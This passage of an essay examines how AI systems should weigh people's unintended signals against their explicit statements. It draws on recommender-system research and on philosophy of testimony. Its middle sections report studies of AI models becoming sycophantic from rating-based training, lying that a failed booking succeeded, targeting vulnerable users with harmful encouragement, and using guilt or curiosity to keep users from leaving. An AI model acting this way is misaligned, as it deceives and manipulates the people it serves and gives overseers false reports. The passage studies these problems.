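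People may also learn to hide their unintended signals. If the assistant answers every sigh with a lecture on taking breaks, half of the people who need help and used to sigh might stop. The likelihood ratio of a sigh then falls to 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. Silence also becomes less informative, because the probability that a silent person needs help rises from 20% to 43%.

This can happen without anyone planning to deceive. Someone who gets help after sighing may sigh more often without noticing, a kind of ritualisation within one person's life. Someone who sighs on purpose but wants it to sound spontaneous is faking an unintended signal, which the philosopher Richard Moran would call tainted evidence. And if everybody openly understands that a sigh summons the assistant, the sigh has become a message, like pressing a call button.

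A sigh is about as easy to fake as the words "I need help", so it is no more reliable than those words once people know how the system responds to it. Its honesty then depends on whether people gain by misleading the system. Most people who don't need an explanation won't sigh to get one, because they would have to sit through it, but they might well sigh to get a refund or move up a queue. Keeping off a carpet is less likely to be faked, because it takes extra steps every day and only someone who cares about the carpet has much reason to take them. A brain response to an error may be even less likely to be faked, if people can't produce one at will.

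### How users steer recommender systems

People already change their behaviour to influence systems that learn from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) analysed how 657 people used a music player built for the experiment. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some people that the software would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. Every participant heard randomly chosen songs, so only what the researchers told them could explain differences between the groups. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second only 6.4.

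Some of this might be people following a hint. But the second group also used likes and dislikes less than people who received no hint, even though its instructions didn't mention those buttons. Cen and colleagues had also told half of all participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song.

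The results are less clear for unintended signals than for deliberate ones. People who read that listening time mattered did not listen for significantly longer or shorter on average, and there was only weak evidence that they varied their listening time more from song to song. But listening time and skips did change when people expected recommendations, so a developer can't assume that behaviour stays natural just because it isn't an explicit rating.

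Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% described doing so, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied widely between attempts. Some people wanted to help the software. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they disliked in order to get more punk. Others wanted to confuse the software or hide information from it, by browsing privately or leaving the room while a video played.

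Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, also found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations. They model this as a game in which the system commits to a recommendation policy, and users then choose what to consume while the system learns their preferences. In this game, people with minority tastes may exaggerate how much they differ from everyone else. A jazz fan who also enjoys chart hits might avoid the hits for fear of being recommended nothing else. One remedy, described in a Caltech seminar announcement, is to tell users that the system won't base recommendations on content that everybody likes.

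Similar behaviour occurs wherever decisions depend on things people can change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) lists documented cases, including school exit exams in New York, pollution monitoring in China and fish vendors in Chile.

### How much weight should a system give a signal people can fake?

A developer might hope to solve the problem by retraining the system on people's new behaviour. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that this isn't enough. Applied to sighs, their model describes how much a person sighs, x, as

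x = η + mwγ

Here η is how much the person would sigh if nothing depended on it, which is what the designer wants to know. The number γ is how readily this person exaggerates, m is how easy exaggeration is for everyone, and w is the weight the system gives to sighs when deciding how much help to offer. A larger weight makes exaggeration more worthwhile, so people exaggerate more.

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, and η and γ vary equally and independently. With the best choice of a constant to add or subtract, the average squared error is

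(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between people. The second is the error from rewarding exaggeration.

| What the designer does | Weight | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores sighs | 0 | 1 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Uses the weight that was right before anyone exaggerated | 1 | 1 |

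A designer who relies on the old data does no better than one who ignores sighs. Retraining removes most of the error, but it settles on a weight of 0.68, which is too high because retraining treats people's current behaviour as fixed. Lowering the weight slightly wastes a little information but reduces exaggeration, and at first the gain is larger than the loss. The designer then has to keep the weight down despite the new data. At a weight of 0.59, people exaggerate so little that a fresh analysis of their behaviour would yield a weight of 0.74. A system that kept updating on its latest logs would raise the weight again, and the exaggeration would return.

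This qualifies the argument for treating every signal as evidence. A system that applies Bayes' rule perfectly to people's past behavior can still choose the wrong policy, because its policy affects their future behavior. The same is true for messages, since people can exaggerate those too. So the model supports giving less weight to signals that are easy to fake, whether or not people intend them as messages.

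Sighs lose information in this model only because people differ in how readily they exaggerate. If everyone added the same amount, the designer could subtract it. These differences can also make the system unfair. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* finds that when one social group can fake more easily than another, a system that selects people will wrongly accept some members of that group and wrongly reject some members of the other.

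Frankel and Kartik's advice can also be wrong if the designer cares about γ itself. In one version of their model, γ measures how much a person stands to gain from a better result. An assistant might reasonably want to give more help to people who value it more, and then their effort to get noticed is useful evidence of how much they value it. In the numerical example, once γ makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to respond to, the best weight is higher than the one retraining would reach.

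### Where the comparison with animals fails

Natural selection works over generations, whereas Cen and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour within minutes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that individual learning and social transmission can also select which signals survive, so the comparison is more than a metaphor. But natural selection can reshape traits that animals can't control, while people mostly learn to change things they can. Clicks and sighs should therefore become unreliable sooner than blushes and brain responses, although people can still hide those by covering a camera or taking off a sensor.

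People also respond to their beliefs about a system, which may be false. In the music experiment, participants' actions had no effect on which songs they heard. If a developer stops using listening time without telling users, the data may stay distorted for as long as users think listening time counts. Frankel and Kartik's remedy has the same limitation, because giving a signal less weight reduces exaggeration only if people know about the change or learn of it from experience.

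The greatest difference from an owl hunting a mouse is that a user and an assistant often have the same goal. The participant who gave a thumbs-up to a song they disliked was trying to ask for more punk, and a system that interpreted it that way would have been right. But the goals of users and systems can conflict when a company profits from keeping people watching, when users compete for something scarce, or when the system learns to manipulate them.

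The user who wants a letter fixed at 3 a.m. has little reason to fake long pauses or deleted drafts. But if that user finds out that the software records them, they may write the next letter in another program and send the assistant one clean sentence. Like the mouse that learns to move less grass, the user will have sent nothing false, but a record without pauses or deletions will no longer be evidence that the user is fine.

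## Which signals give an AI system more room to manipulate people?

Users who know what a system responds to can change their signals to influence it, and the system can also influence users to change their signals. If developers train a system to increase a signal such as clicks, smiles or thumbs-up ratings, the system can do this by giving people what they want or by doing anything else that produces the signal. Training doesn't favour giving people what they want, because the reward depends only on the signal.

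Suppose the developers of the 3 a.m. writing assistant decide that long pauses mean a user is struggling, and reward the assistant for shortening them. The assistant could help by suggesting clearer wording, but it could also finish each sentence before the user has had time to think, or make the user feel slow. The log would show short pauses either way. Training reinforces whatever shortens the pauses, so the assistant could learn to rush users even if the developers didn't want that and the software had no plan to deceive anyone.

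*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "manipulation" only for influence that undermines a person's own choice by exploiting vulnerabilities or concealing its purpose. An assistant that earns a thumbs-up by explaining something well also influences the user, but this isn't manipulation because the user had good reasons to be persuaded.

### Why leaks look more dangerous

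Users can consider whether an answer deserves a thumbs-up before they press the button, but they don't choose their involuntary responses. Few people notice their pupils widening, and those who do can't stop it. A system that tried thousands of phrasings and kept the ones that widened a shopper's pupils could learn to influence the shopper through reactions the shopper didn't know about. The shopper couldn't object to influence they hadn't noticed, and could stop the feedback only by covering the camera.

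The argument applies less strongly to revealing actions, such as watching a video. People know they are watching and can stop, but they rarely think of each minute as asking for more like it, and habits can be hard to break. Most of the evidence concerns actions like these, so the case against rewarding involuntary responses still rests mainly on reasoning.

### The bowl of potato chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

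Their model gives each user of an online platform two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and eventually has enough. The impulsive self reacts to each post, and if a post grips it, the user goes on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self;
- W is what the same time would have been worth elsewhere;
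- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more;
- p is the probability that a post grips the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

The reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the two phases gives

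average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the posts more gripping has these effects:

| Moreishness, p | Average session (posts) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
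| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

The platform would see sessions double in length before the user abruptly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks where welfare reaches zero.

Now suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and instead raises q to 0.9 by offering posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer. Sessions again double to 10 posts, but welfare doubles too. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

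Gripping posts aren't always bad for people, because they may also be worth more. If v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, welfare rises until sessions average about 6 posts, then falls, reaching zero at about 14.5.

The platform in this model is meant only to make its users happy, but it harms them because it treats whatever they keep doing as what they want. The reflective self can refuse only by staying away altogether, which means losing the good posts along with the bad. The model is not neutral, though, because it counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's own.

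### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether a real platform's ranking matched what users said they wanted. Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

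The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement ranking differed from the latest tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
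| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, but it chose political tweets that they said they wanted less. The effect was small, and people slightly preferred the platform's choices for tweets overall.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by their answers and kept the top ten. This version was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore narrow what they see. The comparison is rough, however, because each person's new ranking drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking.

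The Twitter comparison also favors stated preferences because Twitter had built its ranking to raise engagement, while nobody had yet trained a system to raise these survey answers. Deliberate ratings may look more trustworthy partly because less effort has gone into training systems to raise them.

### What happens when developers reward ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery)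 in check. It also believes that the ratings probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and described the ratings as one of several contributors. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports a blunter diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It also reports that in a trial before the release, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Their stated preferences and their behaviour agreed, but both were misleading. Employees who tested the model's tone warned that it felt off, but the company relied on the trial results instead.

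Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user ratings can teach a model to deceive and manipulate people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings to an assistant that admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.

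In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background information about their character and encouraged them to do harm, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

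The usual remedies worked poorly. Harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy task even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but steered more users away from booking, a tactic that is harder to detect.

No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, so the results can't show how often real training produces such behaviour. They do show that a deliberate rating is no protection when the system controls what the rater knows. They also suggest that a system can exploit both kinds of signal together. The thumbs-up supplied the reward, but the model used signs of dependence to select its targets, and a real user might reveal those signs unintentionally. Paid raters are harder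 to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about them.

### Do people notice flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The participants whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot opposed them, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

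Many participants did not recognise the flattery. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other chatbot. The comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery, because the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may be due to its harshness.

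Some agreeable behaviour is also worth rewarding. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that answers that score as socially sycophantic also tend to score as receptive. A receptive style helps people work through disagreements, and a high rating for a warm answer may reflect that benefit.

However, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and about 11 points when the user had stated a belief. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when the user's text had an emotional context. A user who lets distress show may therefore get more agreement when an independent opinion would be most useful.

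People who notice that an AI system is flattering them can protect themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. Many thought OpenAI had made it flattering on purpose to keep them engaged.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six of these apps and end each one with a goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others pretended to hold the user back by force. The sixth app,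 which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies. A commercial interest in engagement could explain this difference, but the audit could not show whether companies had designed the manipulative replies, trained them in by accident or got them from the characters' romantic personas.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with a bot for fifteen minutes. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this effect, and anger helped explain the extra messages that other manipulative replies drew, but enjoyment explained neither.

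The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A system that counted those messages as engagement would treat "I'm leaving now" as a success. The harm came from rewarding the time users spent instead of acting on what they had clearly said.

The most effective reply, the promise of one more thing, also drew the fewest objections. Only 4% of the people who wrote back to it reacted negatively, compared with 33% of those whom the bot "grabbed" by the arm. If companies keep the replies that hold people longest and drop those that provoke complaints, they will tend to end up with manipulation that people don't resent at the time.

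### Preferences that the system changes

A system can also change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if he did. Bob values the first such recommendation at −100, but it converts him, and he values each later one at +100. A system that maximises the total over three or more recommendations will therefore convert him. His clicks will then show that he likes the recommendations, and he will sincerely say so if asked.

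A rating at the end can be even worse than a click at each step. Clicks record Bob's initial dislike, but a final rating comes only from Bob after he has been converted, so it favours converting him even if the system makes just one recommendation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles a final rating, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them.

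Making the system plan less far ahead would remove the reward for converting Bob, since the benefit comes later. But it would not discourage clickbait, which gets attention at once and loses the user's trust afterwards. Relying on Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case, but it would also hold someone to harmful views they later had good reason to give up.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person would prefer the result to being left alone. The two versions of Bob disagree, so under this objective the system could not influence him.

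One advantage of messages here is that people can use them to set limits in advance. Bob could say that he never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he later asks for them. His viewing history might show that he avoids them, but not that he wants the system to refuse such a request. However, a person who tells an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food may later ask for a burger and mean it. The assistant then has two sincere messages that conflict, and it may itself have caused the change of mind.

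### Seeing, withholding and correcting

A signal gives an AI system more room to manipulate people when they can't see what they are revealing, can't withhold it, or can't correct what the system infers from it.

| Signal | Can the person see it? | Can they withhold it? | Can they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary response | Rarely | Only by avoiding the sensor | Rarely, since they don't know what it showed |
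| Time spent in an app | Partly | By leaving | Only if the app also asks them |
| Thumbs-up | Yes | Easily | Yes, if they discover the mistake |
| Written complaint | Yes | Easily | Yes, by explaining further |

Involuntary responses do worst on all three counts, which is a good reason not to train systems to elicit them. The difference between revealing actions and ratings is smaller, and ratings can do worse. Someone who closes an app because it has become tiresome knows more about what they are judging than someone who gives a thumbs-up for a booking that never happened.

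Being able to withhold a signal also gives people only limited protection. ChatGPT users who had never rated an answer still got the flattering model in April 2025, because OpenAI had trained it on other people's ratings. The users who withhold ratings may also be those who would have objected, which would make the remaining ratings look even more favourable.

Correction worked better than ratings and daily visits. Within days of the GPT-4o release, users were complaining that it was absurdly flattering, which OpenAI had not learned from the other two signals. But users could complain only because the flattery was obvious. In Williams and colleagues' therapy task, 98% of users would have had no reason to complain, and the other 2% liked the responses they got.

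Developers can reduce the danger by choosing carefully what they reward, but an AI system can still use unrewarded signals to manipulate people. If developers stop rewarding the 3 a.m. assistant for shortening pauses, it has no incentive to hurry the user. But as long as it is rewarded for every thumbs-up, it can still use the pauses to predict when the user is most likely to welcome flattery.

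## Is a person's word only one more piece of evidence?

Under Bayes' rule, a statement counts as evidence in the same way as a flinch or a pause. David Hume took a similar view in the eighteenth century, holding that we are right to trust what people tell us only because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemology of Testimony*). Thomas Reid replied that children are right to trust others before they have any such experience. Moran (2005) objected on different grounds in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, arguing that someone who tells us something gives us a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence.

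### Moran's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Evidence loses its value when we learn that somebody produced it to make us believe something. A footprint shows who was in the garden, unless someone planted it for the detective to find.
2. Speakers produce their words on purpose, usually to make a listener believe something.
3. If a statement were only evidence of what the speaker believes, we should therefore distrust it like a planted footprint and prefer signs that the speaker can't control. Ideally, we would ignore speech and read minds.
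4. But we don't treat ordinary statements as tainted. If a friend tells you that a shop closes early, it doesn't worry you that she said so deliberately.
5. So telling must give listeners a reason of another kind.

Moran calls what the speaker gives an assurance. When your friend tells you that the shop closes early, she openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and you can complain to her if it isn't true. If you had only seen her hurrying towards the shop, you might have drawn the same conclusion, but you could not have blamed her if it was wrong.

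In *The exchange of words*, a sympathetic review of Moran's later book of that name, Faulkner (2021) compares telling with apologising. A brain scan might show that someone is sorry, but the person they hurt may still need an apology, because apologising is a way of taking responsibility.

Moran also uses an example from Michelangelo Antonioni's film *Blow-Up*, which Petroff discusses in *Understanding that We're Getting Told*. A photographer takes pictures of a couple in a park and later finds that one of them seems to show the man's corpse in the bushes. The photograph is evidence of a death whatever the photographer believed when he took it, and he learns about the body from it just as a stranger could. If he had sketched the scene for a friend instead, the sketch would be no reason to believe in the corpse unless the friend could rely on what he believed and why he drew it. Grice had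 used a similar contrast to explain what it is to mean something. Moran adds that a person who offers a sketch as a report vouches for it.

As Schmitt explains in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran seems to have a theory in two stages. First, the speaker's assurance makes their words a reason for belief. Second, whether it is a good reason depends on such things as the speaker's sincerity and knowledge, so Moran doesn't conclude that we should believe everything people tell us.

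Telling someone something also doesn't require planning. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, imagines a tennis player who blurts out to her friend, "you are so competitive!" Moran counts such outbursts as telling, unlike words that someone says while asleep or because of electrical stimulation of the brain. By this standard, a user who sends a hasty message and regrets it has still told the assistant something, while a user who types "I can't cope" and deletes it before sending has not.

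### Graham's replies

The philosopher Peter Graham (2020), who also reviewed Moran's book, rejects the first step of the argument. A planted footprint is suspicious because we imagine that someone planted it to mislead the detective. If someone produces evidence for our benefit, we have no reason to discount it. Graham's example is a theist who believes that God deliberately produced all the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could read God's thoughts. The theist has no reason to regard that evidence as fraudulent.

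Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles supports Graham. People's deliberate detours made their routes better evidence, because they and their audience wanted the same thing. When interests conflict, as when people sigh to get a refund, acting on purpose makes the evidence worse. So Moran's first step is not true in general, and without it he has not shown that telling can't be evidence.

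Graham also rejects the idea that we usually have better evidence than speech of what people believe. An observer could learn that Moran likes Proust by watching him read Proust from beginning to end. But nobody could discover his views on telling without reading his book or asking him. We can learn a vast number of beliefs only by being told them. A household robot faces the same limitation, since no record of how people walk round a carpet will show that they are keeping it for a sister who returns in the spring.

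Graham's last reply is the most important for the design of AI systems. He accepts that people sometimes give assurances in Moran's sense, and that doing so differs from walking to the fridge in a way that shows there is beer in it. But many philosophers use "evidence" and "reason" interchangeably, and in that sense an assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence. The listener can reason that the speaker would not have invited complaints without good grounds for what she said. Graham also doubts that all telling involves assurance. Small children tell us where their toys are without guaranteeing anything, and someone who says "I think the shop is shut" makes a hedged assertion without giving an assurance.

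Other critics argue that taking responsibility does not by itself support a belief. Moran compares assuring with promising, but Schmitt contrasts the two. If I carelessly promise to weed your garden, you still have a good reason to rely on me, because the promise binds me. But if I carelessly assure you that it rained in Portland, my willingness to take the blame does not make rain any more likely. Schmitt concludes that an assurance may give you a practical reason to trust me without giving you a reason to think what I said is true.

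Moran's answer, as Faulkner reports it, is that a speaker who knows it rained makes her grounds available to you by telling you so. Her responsibility is not itself evidence that it rained. You can ask whether her grounds are good only once you understand that she is telling you something. This more modest position explains how reasons pass from one person to another, but how good those reasons are still depends on ordinary facts about the speaker.

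### Telling as a bet

In *Why Take Our Word For It?*, Maitra and Nolan (2008) defend a middle position they call the staking view. They agree with Moran that it matters that speakers choose to speak and can be blamed for what they say, but they think this matters because it provides evidence. Speakers stake their reputations on what they tell people, much as gamblers stake money. If Dean bets heavily that it will rain tomorrow, he has probably checked the forecast, so his bet is some evidence of rain.

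A little arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a speaker would gain B by getting a listener to believe something false, and would lose a reputation worth R if the listener found out, which happens with probability d. Lying is worthwhile only if

B > d × R

If a lie gains the speaker 2 (B) and has a 0.25 chance of being detected (d), lying to a close friend whose trust is worth 20 has an expected loss of 5, which is more than the gain, while lying to a stranger whose trust is worth 4 has an expected loss of only 1. This fits several of Maitra and Nolan's observations: we believe friends more readily than passers-by, we are wary of anonymous sources, and people who say "take my word for it" are offering to lose more if they turn out to be wrong.

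The staking view also gives listeners a way to handle conflicts between words and other evidence. Maitra and Nolan imagine two hill walkers whose friend Betsy has assured them that a certain route is best, although it looks unpromising from below. The walkers can weigh Betsy's word against what they see if her word is evidence. But if it is another kind of reason, they need a different way to compare the two, and Maitra and Nolan complain that supporters of the assurance view have not supplied one. An AI system has the same problem when it hears a person say "I'm fine" and also records long pauses.

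The two views agree more than one might expect about people who overhear a statement. On Graham's reading, Moran thinks that an eavesdropper gets the same reason to believe the statement as the person addressed, although only the person addressed may complain if it is false. Graham compares this with speed limits, which only the police can enforce but which give every driver a reason to expect others not to drive much too fast. Maitra and Nolan also think that an eavesdropper can have the same evidence. So if a voice assistant overhears one person telling another that the milk has gone off, it has as much reason to believe this as the listener does, but nobody owes the assistant an explanation if the milk is fresh.

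### What is the speaker doing?

Listeners have to recognise an assurance before they can accept it. Moran thinks facts about the speaker's reliability matter only after the listener understands what kind of speech act the speaker is performing, such as a promise or an assertion. Petroff replies that listeners often need evidence about the speaker and the situation to work that out. If Mary comes in covered with snow and says it's a beautiful day, Bill can tell she is joking because he has seen the blizzard.

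Petroff's most serious example is a Louisiana case. By her account, which draws on a *Washington Post* report, Warren Demesme told the detectives questioning him, "just give me a lawyer, dog". A request for a lawyer should have made them stop, but they carried on and said they thought he was asking for a "lawyer dog". The court ruled that his words were ambiguous and let the prosecution keep what he said afterwards as evidence. Petroff suggests that the detectives misunderstood him because of prejudice against a young black man.

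She doesn't abandon the assurance view. She thinks people interpret evidence to recognise an assurance, which is different from treating the assurance itself as evidence. So an AI system can legitimately use leaks even if Moran is right. For example, a sarcastic tone can show that "I'm fine" was not meant as an assurance. But the detectives' explanation shows how a listener who would rather not act on a plain statement can claim to find it unclear. A system with years of data about a user will always have material for another interpretation.

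### The user who says "I'm fine"

Suppose the 3 a.m. writing assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that its user is fine, and that 90% of users who are fine would write "I'm fine", as would 60% of those who aren't. Reading "I'm fine" raises the probability to 0.6. If a record with long pauses and deleted drafts, treated as a single signal, is three times as common among users who aren't fine, it lowers the probability to 1/3, and the assistant concludes that the user probably isn't fine.

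If the figures are right, the evidence supports this conclusion. But suppose the user then writes "really, I'm fine". If past logs show that distressed users insist more often than others, the assistant should believe the user even less, and further denials might again lower the probability that the user is fine. People sometimes reason this way about their friends, and they are sometimes right. The user, however, can no longer settle the question by answering it. According to Faulkner, any listener who treats a statement as merely a clue undermines it as an act of telling.

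Even if Moran is wrong, an assistant that never relies on what users say may also be left with worse evidence. On the staking view, people are careful about what they say because others will rely on it and remember if it was false, so such an assistant gives users less reason to be careful. In this case, the user already risks little reputation by saying "I'm fine", because an assistant with no memory of past conversations can't think less of them for lying, and nobody is likely to check. But the user may also have less to gain by lying to software than to a worried friend.

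Taking the user's word doesn't free the assistant's developers from responsibility either. In another of Maitra and Nolan's examples, Irene relies on Betsy's word when she sends a driver down a supposed shortcut, and they get lost. "But Betsy told me" is a poor excuse unless Betsy has usually given good directions. Similarly, a developer whose assistant ignored signs of an overdose because the user said "I'm fine" would need a reason to think such answers are reliable.

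### Can an AI system accept an assurance?

On Moran's account, the listener must be able to take up what the speaker offers. Lawlor develops this into the idea that telling is something speaker and listener do together. The speaker proposes to give the listener a reason, and a reason arises only if the listener accepts, or perhaps if a reasonable listener would. Some theories of joint action require the participants to have intentions about each other's intentions, while others require only shared goals and expectations. Lawlor notes that children act jointly with others before they can form intentions about other people's intentions. A chatbot is more likely to meet the simpler standard.

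*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that an AI could meet a stricter standard. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Sparrow and Flenady argue that asserting something means making a commitment one may have to defend, so only a being that others can hold responsible can assert anything. They think that machines are like a parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" at red things but asserts nothing, and that a machine's outputs justify a belief only when a person vouches for them.

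Their paper is mainly about machines as speakers, but they also hold that evaluating reasons requires moral agency, and that people gain the standing to make claims by recognising one another as answerable. If so, a machine can neither give nor accept an assurance. It can record that the user wrote "I'm fine" and estimate whether that is true, as every listener does according to Hume's theory.

Not everyone accepts this picture of machines. Freiman, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the usual theories exclude AI systems because of human-centred assumptions, and proposes a separate category of AI testimony. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people already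 treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation. People argue with chatbots and get frustrated by evasive answers, and companies encourage this by building systems that apologise and correct themselves.

A person or company behind the software can accept an assurance even if the software can't. Someone who tells an insurer's chatbot that they have never made a claim, when they have, has lied to the insurer, and the insurer can complain. The right to complain matters little when a user says "I'm fine", because probably nobody at the company will read it and the user is the one most likely to suffer if it is false. Saying it mainly weakens the user's own complaint, since someone who has said they are fine and asked only for help with a letter can hardly object, in ordinary circumstances, that the assistant just fixed the letter.

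### If a scanner were better than words

Suppose a scanner could show without error whether users believe they are fine. If telling matters only as evidence of what the speaker believes, an assistant with this scanner would learn nothing from hearing "I'm fine" and could stop listening for it. If Moran is right, the scanner shows the assistant what the user believes, but the user still hasn't told it anything or vouched for anything. Only his view supports the claim that a statement gives a reason for belief that unintended signals can't replace, however accurately a sensor reads them.

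Much of the practical difference between messages and leaks remains without that claim. Graham grants that assuring is a distinct act and gives the listener a right to complain, so people can be answerable for a false statement without being answerable for a misleading sigh. Asking is still the only way to find out many things. Moran's view also lets an assistant doubt "I'm fine", because a user may be insincere or mistaken, and leaks can be evidence of either. "Just fix the letter" is a request, which the assistant can follow or refuse but cannot believe, so its force does not depend on the outcome of this dispute about belief.

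## Can an unintended signal instruct, permit or refuse?

A user who writes "just fix the letter" almost certainly wants the assistant to fix it. A good enough record of the user's pauses and drafts might have shown the same wish before the user asked. But the request also gives the assistant permission to fix the letter, and gives the user grounds to complain if the assistant does something else. An assistant that rewrote the letter unasked would be meddling, even if it had guessed right.

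Orders, consent and refusals all change what other people may or must do. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that we recognise these powers because it is useful for people to be able to change rights and duties when they wish to. An involuntary response can't serve that purpose because people don't choose it. If a blush could count as agreement to sell a house, for example, owners would have less control over their houses.

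### What an order adds to a wish

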